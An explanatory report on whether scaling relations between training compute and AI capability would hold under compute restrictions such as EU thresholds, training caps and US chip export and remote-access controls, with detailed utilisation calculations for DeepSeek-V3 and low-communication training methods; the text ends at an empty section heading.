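# Which links between training compute and AI capability would survive a restriction on compute

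## What it means for a link between compute and capability to survive a policy

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and the relationship has been regular enough for companies to plan their spending by it. Governments now act on it too, through export controls that limit who can buy advanced AI chips and some laws that impose duties on developers whose models pass a compute threshold. Predictions about the effects of such rules have to rely on past data, which come mostly from developers who could buy most of the compute they wanted. A restriction (any rule that limits, prices or sets conditions on a developer's access to compute, chips or stronger models) changes the conditions those developers work under, and may therefore change the link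 between compute and capability.

### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The cost of training depends mainly on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable weights inside the model), and D, the number of tokens it processes. For each token the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. That pass costs about twice as much because, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains, it requires gradients for the inputs as well as for the weights. The sum is the 6N operations per token that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave as an estimate, and for a whole training run:

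C ≈ 6 × N × D

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this shortcut with a fuller count for six models and found that the fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the shortcut's estimate.

More compute buys a lower loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

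L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for limited model size and the third is the penalty for limited training data. Together they make up the reducible loss. The coefficients A and B scale these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and dataset grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Each doubling of N therefore removes about a fifth of the second term, however large the model already is. For Chinchilla, the model that the team built to test its results, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two penalties come to 0.08 and 0.16 and the predicted loss to about 1.94.

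*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the formula to models that generate text by refining a whole passage in steps. The same form still applied, but the best use of a given compute budget shifted to 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's recipe prescribes, and correspondingly fewer parameters.

Loss is not itself a measure of capability, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks, or fixed sets of scored tasks. Benchmark scores also tend to rise predictably with compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but it calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and warns that they may fail beyond the observed range. A restriction raises a different problem, because it can change the relationship at levels of compute that developers have already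 reached many times.

### Fitted numbers also record choices

The earlier model Gopher used about as much training compute as Chinchilla, but its developers spent it on 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives that combination a loss of about 1.99, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. Their choice was in line with the scaling research of the time, which recommended using a tenfold larger budget to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. A line plotting loss against compute for the large models of 2020 and 2021 would therefore have reflected the earlier advice as well as the way neural networks learn. The line moved when the advice changed, without any change in how neural networks learn.

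Economists have argued about this problem for decades. In the 1960s and 1970s they built large statistical models of national economies, estimated the coefficients from past data, and ran the models under different policies to see which turned out best. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argued that these comparisons were worthless. The coefficients summarise what households and firms decide to do, and those decisions are sensible responses to the conditions they face, including policy. A new policy therefore changes the decisions, which changes the coefficients. In Lucas's notation, the models treated a set of behavioural parameters θ as fixed, but these should be written θ(λ), where λ describes the policy in force.

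The textbook case is the Phillips curve, which *Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) also uses. Past data linked higher inflation to lower unemployment, and economists wrongly concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise. Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment is closer to a restriction on compute. The standard estimates assumed that firms would treat any tax change as permanent. But if firms expect a credit to disappear, they hurry to buy equipment while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a credit which is absent for five years on average and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method implied. The credit is the same size in both calculations, and only the firms' expectations differ. Expectations could matter in the same way for chip controls. A developer who expects a control to lapse next year may wait or use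 the chips it already has, while one who expects it to stay has reason to redesign its training methods.

Lucas granted that the models he attacked forecast well in the short run, but he denied that this had any bearing on their usefulness for comparing policies. Scaling forecasts also have a good record, but it dates from a period when access to compute was fairly free, and it likewise has no bearing on their usefulness for comparing policies.

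Lucas's argument shows that coefficients can move, but not how far. *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* (Sergi, 2018) points out that he offered no statistical test in 1976. Three years later, he and Thomas Sargent wrote that whether a given model would hold up was an empirical question. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) notes that Jacob Marschak had described the problem in 1953 but thought that very few policy changes would alter the underlying relations. Statistical tests before and after a restriction on compute can help to answer how much it changes the coefficients that link compute to capability.

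In the 1930s Ragnar Frisch called a relation autonomous to the degree that it continues to hold when other relations around it change. Trygve Haavelmo illustrated this in 1944 with a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure very exactly how the car's top speed depends on the position of the throttle. The measurements are good enough for driving on that road, but they may fail as soon as some part of the car wears out, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. Haavelmo added that a relation built by combining several others is usually less autonomous than its parts and never more so. The trend linking chips to capability is such a relation. It combines the supply of chips, the share of their speed that training uses, the scaling law, and the connection between loss and benchmark scores, so a restriction that disturbs any one of these disturbs the trend.

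### Structural, constant so far, causal

Economists call a relation structural when policy leaves it unchanged. Rust, in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, warns that there may be no parameter that survives every policy. The term is therefore useful only if one says which policies it covers. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, defines structural parameters as those that stay the same under a class of interventions, "not necessarily all interventions", and adds that the term has nothing to do with the form of the equation or the method of estimating it. Here, a relation is structural for a stated class of policies if its parameters would be the same under any policy in that class. For example, E in the scaling law depends on how predictable the text is, so a cap on chips gives no direct reason to expect it to change. A copyright rule that changed which text developers could use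 might well change E, so E can be structural for the cap without being structural for the copyright rule.

A relation that has been constant so far may or may not be structural. For example, a given throttle setting produces the same speed as long as the car stays on a flat road. A steady trend from years when developers could buy compute without restriction is evidence about what would happen under policies that keep conditions similar, but it is little evidence about other policies.

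A link can be causal and still change under a restriction. Researchers who train a series of models set the compute themselves and measure the result, and *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) describes scaling laws as the product of such controlled experiments. The evidence that compute lowers loss is therefore about as good as causal evidence gets. But these experiments measure the effect of compute with the training method held fixed. Developers may change their methods under a restriction, and the size of the effect could then change too.

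### Moving along the curve and shifting it

If a developer's methods stay the same, its capability at each level of compute traces a curve, and a cut in compute moves the developer down that curve. A better method raises capability at every level of compute, so the whole curve shifts up. In an essay quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gives the example of an innovation worth a twofold "compute multiplier", which lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million.

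A simple equation can hold both kinds of change:

capability = a + b log(C × g)

Here g is the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to a fixed baseline, and C × g is effective compute. With logarithms to base 10, b is the number of capability points gained from a tenfold rise in effective compute. If C had no effect on g, the slope of capability against log C would be b, and a forecaster could estimate it directly from the data. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes a comparable factor at an earlier step, the efficiency with which physical resources are turned into compute, and separates it from the law linking compute to loss.

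There are good reasons to think that g does respond. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods, which makes g rise with C. Scarcity could work the other way, by giving them a stronger motive to economise. Let e be the elasticity of g with respect to C, that is, the percentage change in g that goes with a 1% change in C. (It has no connection with the E of the scaling law.) If e is constant, g = g₀ × C^e, where g₀ is a constant, and substituting gives:

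capability = a + b log g₀ + b(1 + e) log C

The observed slope is b(1 + e). Each change in compute has also brought a change in method, so the observed points lie on different curves, and the line through them is steeper or flatter than any one of those curves.

As an invented example, suppose that b = 1 and that e was +0.2 while developers could buy compute freely. The observed slope is then 1.2, and a forecaster who trusts it will predict that a tenfold cut in compute causes a loss of 1.2 points. But if scarcity makes developers economise so hard that e is −0.3 from the day of the cut, the slope falls to 0.7.

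| Elasticity e | Efficiency g after a tenfold cut in C | Fall in effective compute | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.63 of its old level | 15.8-fold | −1.2 |
| 0 | unchanged | 10-fold | −1.0 |
| −0.3 | about double | 5-fold | −0.7 |

The forecast is too large by 0.5 points, even though b did not change. In this example, b is structural for the restriction but the observed slope is not. The table also assumes that g₀ adjusts to keep efficiency the same just before and just after the rule takes effect. A rule that made developers lose good methods at once, for instance by cutting them off from stronger models they had been learning from, would shift the curve immediately, in addition to any change in slope.

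The value of b can't be determined from data on compute and capability alone. The slope equals b(1 + e), so a slope of 1.2 fits both b = 1 with e = 0.2 and b = 0.8 with e = 0.5. If scarcity then sets e at −0.3, the slope would be 0.7 in the first case and 0.56 in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires a separate estimate of b from models that use the same methods but different amounts of compute.

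Even the slope b holds only over a limited range of compute. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line against log C must eventually bend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to scores during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Both matched the scores well within the fitted range, but which one better predicted later scores varied by run and benchmark. If the slope changes after a restriction, the cause may therefore be an ordinary bend in the curve rather than a change in anyone's behaviour.

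*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this structure in a real forecast. It measures an AI agent's capability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that the agent completes half the time. In its model, compute both trains the AI and runs the experiments that improve methods, so the slope of log horizon against log compute is again a fixed-method slope multiplied by one plus an elasticity. The paper estimates the fixed-method slope at about 0.454, using models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. This evidence is thin, and the fit levels off somewhat at the top. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for the elasticity, which makes the whole slope about 0.89.

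The figure of 0.95 holds only if a company's research staff grows in step with its compute. Staff account for about two thirds of the weight in that estimate. If hiring does not follow compute, the part that does is about 0.31, and the slope drops to 0.60. Whitfill and colleagues think this matters little for their own question, because halving compute growth would still slow time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They also expect staff and compute to slow together, because the same investment pays for both. That seems right for a fall in funding. But a company under an export control on chips can keep hiring, so the lower slope is probably the better starting point for that policy, before allowing for how scarcity affects which problems researchers choose.

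## Naming the restriction and the links it acts on

The same cut in compute can have different effects depending on its cause, so a forecast has to start with the particular restriction and the step between chips and capability that it affects first. The steps are:

rated chip operations × utilisation × method efficiency = effective compute

effective compute and data → loss

loss, post-training and inference compute → capability

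Rated chip operations are the number of operations a developer's chips could perform at full speed in the time available. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training uses, and multiplying the two gives training compute, C. The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same calculation in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models: number of chips × seconds of use × rated speed × utilisation. In one of its examples, a language model is trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, training takes about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Method efficiency is g in the earlier equation.

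Data is a separate input at the second step because buying chips does not produce more text. At the third step, a developer can also raise a model's scores through post-training or inference compute. Post-training is any training, such as reinforcement learning, that comes after the first large text-prediction stage (pre-training). Inference compute is the compute the finished model uses when it answers or acts.

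The steps also affect each other, since a rule that reduces the supply of chips leaves fewer for the experiments that raise g.

### Duties above a compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7,800 H100s running for 30 days at the speed and utilisation in the Commission's example. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Those powers include restricting a model's access to the market and fining its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

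The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold. Under the article, a model can also qualify for the same category through its benchmark results or by Commission designation. The Commission can change the threshold as methods and hardware improve.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it when he took office. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

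A threshold mainly affects developers near it. A company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP has the same EU duties if it doubles the run, so the rule gives it little reason to use less compute. A company planning 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid the presumption by training a slightly smaller model, or by moving some of the work into compute that the law does not count.

### Counted compute and compute used

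The law counts compute spent on improving a model before its release, which excludes inference compute spent on users' requests afterwards. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by a model) as examples of what counts. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers must include all compute that directly updates the model's parameters, and the compute behind any models whose weights they merge into it. They must also include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if they discard most of it.

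The guidelines leave out several other costs:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something
- the training of a "parent" model used in distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one)
- the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning

The omitted compute can exceed the compute counted. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters, has it write 2 trillion tokens, and uses the best half to help train a model with 100 billion parameters.

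| Use of compute | FLOP | Counted for the smaller model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the smaller model on 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens of private text | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the larger model on 10 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Failed and exploratory runs | 1 × 10^25 | No |

The figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows the guidelines. The counted total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, while the developer has used 4.9 × 10^25, more than five times as much. The larger model would cross the threshold on its own, but it may belong to another company. The guidelines also allow estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so when the reported count is 9.2 × 10^24, the true count could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25.

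If a threshold leads developers to move work into uncounted compute, their models will become more capable at each level of counted compute. This would look like a gain in method efficiency to anyone who estimates the link between compute and capability from reported figures, but the developers would only have changed where they used compute.

Researchers' figures have a similar problem, because they do not measure quite what the law measures. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates are widely used, counts both pre-training and post-training but leaves out synthetic data. A forecaster who combines such estimates with legal filings therefore mixes different quantities.

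### The dispute over thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators need a measure that is cheap, available before training starts and open to outside checks. Training compute meets these conditions because developers plan it in advance and cloud providers can verify it. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a better guide to risk, but they can't be run until a model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and use the tests to determine what safeguards a developer needs.

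Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter such as a compute threshold, every new model would have to go through tests too expensive for most startups, though not for the largest developers. Alternative filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release, when it may be too late.

*Beyond FLOPs*, a law-journal article, objects that a fixed threshold goes out of date. It cites research suggesting that better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 would take about 10^24 in December 2026. This seems to be a reason to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. As compute gets cheaper, smaller companies cross the threshold, and experience may show that models just above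 it are fairly harmless.

In a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI raised the more basic objection that moving the threshold would not be enough, because some kinds of training add far more capability per operation than others. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably built on the earlier GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. That training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer, which uses inference compute that does not count toward the threshold.

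Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That reason has since weakened. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

The same problem affects companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In an example from Epoch AI, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. A company that improved another developer's model in the same way would stay below the one-third threshold.

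The case for a first filter still holds for the largest models. Epoch AI itself expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most compute. The case is much weaker for models just below the threshold, especially those trained on the outputs of larger ones. Forecasters can learn little about the slope even from a filter that works well, because it can pick out the most capable models without showing how much capability a developer would lose with less compute.

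### Caps on training runs

A hard cap would forbid any training run above a set size. Such caps are still only proposals, although slowing frontier AI development has support inside the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei wants outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety. An agreement to slow down would need a measure of speed, and training compute is an obvious candidate.

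A cap limits C for each run but not the developer's stock of chips. The developer could therefore use all its chips for thousands of smaller experiments, which would help it find better methods. In the earlier invented example, a tenfold cut in compute caused a loss of 1.2 points because g fell along with C. If a cap makes the largest run ten times smaller but experiments continue as before, g need not fall, and the loss is 1.0 point. The developer could also use the spare chips for inference, or for post-training if the cap does not count it.

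### Export controls on chips

US export controls reduce the supply of chips, so they affect experiments and inference as well as large training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of the controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. That rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth. An October 2023 revision dropped the bandwidth test, which brought in chips that Nvidia had redesigned for the Chinese market. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up licensing worldwide, but the government never enforced it, so its date is a poor choice for measuring the effect of a restriction.

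Under the controls, Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad that they could not import, because the bureau's export rules did not cover cloud computing. The bureau had decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue.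 Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 50% utilisation, these would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations.

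The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group linked closely enough to work as one. A developer might still be able to rent smaller amounts of compute at separate sites for experiments or inference, but linking those sites for one large training run would probably bring them under the limit. If so, the limit will restrict large training runs more than other uses of rented chips.

How much compute Chinese developers lose will also depend on enforcement and on China's own chip production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, compares American computing capacity with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strict action on remote access and smuggling, and an end to export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, would together double the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly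 on how quickly China expands production. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who expect a halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips. They say these chips can already handle many inference tasks, which could free the remaining Nvidia chips for training.

### Limits on access to stronger models

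A developer can also lose access to other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to stop rivals from distilling theirs, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that their safeguards have helped delay the next large model from China's Z.AI. Learning from a stronger model reduces the compute a developer needs for a given result, so losing access lowers method efficiency first, even if the developer keeps all its chips.

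Several restrictions can also apply at once. The Business Times' sources expect the remote access rule to delay Z.AI's model further, and the release date alone will not show how much of the delay each restriction caused.

| Restriction | Link acted on first | Choices left open to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Duties above a threshold (EU, 10^25 FLOP) | Counted training compute, mainly for developers near the threshold | Accept the duties, train a slightly smaller model, or move work into uncounted compute |
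| Hard cap on training runs (proposed) | Training compute of each run | Use spare chips for experiments and inference, or for post-training if the cap omits it |
| Chip export controls (October 2022 and October 2023) | Rated chip operations | Keep older chips longer, raise utilisation, buy domestic chips, or rent abroad within the 2026 limits |
| Remote access rule (19 November 2026) | Rated chip operations, through rented chips | Rely on data centres that obtain a licence, rent smaller amounts at separate sites, or use chips at home |
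| Limits on access to strong models | Method efficiency | Learn from models that remain available, train a large model to learn from, or collect more data |

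## Measuring how much of a chip's rated compute reaches training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that training uses. It is well below 100% because chips in a training cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. A restriction on chips can change utilisation because it affects which chips developers use and how much effort they put into reducing this waiting.

### Why chips wait for data

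A chip can fetch the numbers it works on from its own memory, from another chip in the same server or from a different server, and each source is slower than the one before. An Nvidia H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads its memory at 3,300 gigabytes per second (GB/s), according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), an Epoch AI newsletter. Its links to neighbouring chips carry 900 GB/s, or 450 in each direction. A common network adapter between servers carries 50 GB/s each way. To run at its full rate, the chip therefore has to perform about 300 operations for each byte it reads from memory, 2,200 for each byte from a neighbouring chip and 20,000 for each byte from another server.

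Training usually meets the first condition. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, and the model performs two operations with it for each token, so processing about 300 tokens at a time is enough to keep the chip busy. Training processes many thousands at once. A model that writes text for users generates one token at a time for each user, so it often doesn't meet the condition. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports how fast the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, the Chinese-market version of the H100. Each chip processes 4,026 tokens of new prompts per second and generates 1,850 tokens of output per second. At 2N operations per token, that is about 30% of the chip's 16-bit rating for processing prompts and 14% for generating output.

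Traffic between chips depends on how developers divide the work. Large training runs combine several methods:

| Method | What each chip holds | What travels | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model, or a share of one, and its own portion of the text | Corrections to the weights (gradients), once per training step | Heavy bursts between servers |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, several times within each layer | Constant heavy load, so it needs the fast links inside a server |
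| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Results at the boundary between one chip's layers and the next | Light load, but chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts" | Each token's intermediate results, out to its experts and back | Heavy load inside and between servers |

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token.

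Even unrestricted chips can lose most of their speed this way. In *Pier*, Fan and Zhang (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using plain data parallelism. They got 42.7% of the throughput of perfect scaling on 32 Nvidia A100s, and only 34.6% on 64 of the newer GH200s. Faster chips make the problem worse if the links do not keep up. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth takes more than three years to double. At those rates, the number of operations a chip must perform per byte doubles about every two and a half years.

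### How control criteria shaped the H800 and H20

Chip designers can trade arithmetic speed against memory speed and link speed. In the chips it made for China, Nvidia reduced whichever of these the export rules measured.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted only chips that exceeded both its arithmetic speed limit and its link speed limit, so Nvidia could keep the H100's arithmetic speed in an export version, the H800, by slowing the links. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, gives the link limit as 600 GB/s, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the H800's NVLink, the connection between chips in a server, runs at 400 GB/s instead of 900. Nvidia also reduced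 the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability, according to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2023 the Bureau dropped the link criterion, kept the existing limit on arithmetic and added one on performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area. The new main limit is a total processing performance of 4,800, with a lower tier that starts at 2,400 for chips of moderate density and at 1,600 for denser ones, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication. In practice, a large chip has to score below 2,400 to avoid both tiers. That is fewer than 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15% of an H100's speed.

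Nvidia's H20 has little arithmetic speed but fast memory, which the rule did not measure. A chip with 150 trillion operations per second and the H100's memory speed needs only about 45 operations per byte to stay busy, compared with 300 for the H100, so it is well suited to generating text. It should also reach high utilisation in training, but its low rating limits how much compute it can deliver. At 70% utilisation it would perform 105 trillion operations per second, less than a third of what DeepSeek got from each H800.

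### Working out DeepSeek-V3's utilisation

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains the numbers for a full calculation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them, and only those count towards training compute. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the run's roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations by those chip-seconds gives about 343 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35% of the chip's 16-bit rating.

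Zhao and colleagues report 39% for the same model. The difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in a passage. The 6ND shortcut omits these comparisons and gives 222 billion operations per token, while Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion. Their other figure, 44%, also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not need.

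The choice of rating matters even more. V3's training used 8-bit arithmetic for most matrix multiplications, and these chips can in theory run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. Every percentage is therefore half as large when measured against the 8-bit rating instead of the 16-bit one.

| Method of counting | Trillion operations per second per chip | Share of 16-bit rating | Share of 8-bit rating |
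|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND shortcut | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Including the attention the model needs | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Including all attention comparisons | 432 | 44% | 22% |

DeepSeek kept attention and several other parts of the model in higher precision, so the true ceiling lies between the two ratings. A forecaster can use any row of the table, but has to use the same one for every chip and every year. Otherwise, switching rows could look like the effect of a restriction.

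The reported hours also suggest that the run lost unusually little time to interruptions. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is almost exactly the reported total and leaves hardly any time for breakdowns. Most forecasts start from less information. A forecaster who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 50% utilisation, as in the European Commission's example, would have put V3's training compute 44% too high, at 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

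### How DeepSeek worked around the slower links

DeepSeek designed V3 and its training software for the links it had between chips. It avoided tensor parallelism during training because that method would have put the most traffic on the links that Nvidia had slowed. This left less free memory on each chip, so the engineers recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them and kept others in 8-bit form.

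DeepSeek relied on pipeline and expert parallelism, spreading each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Sending tokens to their experts took about as long as the computation, so doing the two in turn would have left the chips idle for roughly half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches of text into the pipeline from both ends, so that a chip can work on one batch while the results of another are being sent.

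DeepSeek also reduced traffic between servers by limiting each token to four of them. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts that V3 chooses between in a layer, and without the limit these could be on eight different servers. The token crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster NVLink then passes it to the right chips. The limit at least halves the worst-case traffic between servers, but it also restricts which experts can work on the same token, so the hardware influenced the model's design as well as its running speed.

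Communication that overlaps with computation still uses part of the chip. DeepSeek assigned 20 of each H800's 132 processing blocks (15%) to moving data instead of computing. In Zhao and colleagues' published timings, chips were also idle for about 2 of every 20 seconds while the pipeline filled and emptied.

The 8-bit arithmetic could have reduced accuracy, so DeepSeek first tried it on two smaller models, training each on about 1 trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic. The Chinchilla formula can convert this difference into compute. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, a rise of 0.25% is about 0.005, and offsetting it with a larger model and more data takes roughly 13% more compute. Even at this upper limit, 8-bit arithmetic is worth using because it may run twice as fast. The same conversion works for other methods that save time but raise loss.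 For example, a method that raises throughput by 10% and loss by 0.25% probably isn't worth using.

Without a matching run on H100s, nobody can say how much the slower links slowed DeepSeek's training. The number of chips was probably a tighter limit. According to Zhao and colleagues, the network design could support 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

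### Training with less communication

DualPipe hides communication, while other methods make it less frequent. The best known of these is DiLoCo, which Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey of training across scattered computers. Groups of chips train separate copies of the model and exchange results only once every 500 steps. A second procedure then combines each group's changes into a common model and sends it out.

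Exchanging gradients less often can save a lot of time. The gradients of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, which one 50 GB/s adapter sends in about 3 seconds. Dong and colleagues say bandwidth between distant sites can fall to hundreds of megabits per second. At 500 megabits per second, a single exchange takes 37 minutes. Doing this at every step would make training impractical, but doing it once every 500 steps adds only 4.5 seconds to the average step.

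But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can raise the loss. Fan and Zhang found that plain DiLoCo did worse than standard training on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, in loss and on other tasks. An earlier scaling study reported that DiLoCo gave a lower loss than standard training for larger models, but Fan and Zhang object that the study did not test the models on tasks. Their version, Pier, trains normally for the first tenth of the run and then changes over gradually. It matched standard training on loss and on 13 tasks, and ran 2.7 times as fast on 256 A100s, or up to 3.7 times with less frequent exchanges. A 7-billion-parameter model trained 2.2 times as fast on 128 A100s.

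Those gains came from clusters that had been losing more than half their speed to communication. DeepSeek could not have gained as much, since 2.7 times its 39% would exceed the chip's 16-bit rating. The models were also small by current standards. Two other successors cut traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, and SparseLoCo sends only about 1–3% of the values. Fan and Zhang report that SparseLoCo had a lower loss than both standard training and DiLoCo, though its developers tested it on only three tasks.

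If these methods work for much larger models, they could weaken the US limit on remote access to chips, which counts separate sites together only if they are closely linked. A developer might train one model across several small rented sites that exchange data only a few times a day, and it is unclear whether regulators would count those sites together.

### Results on slower systems and Huawei chips

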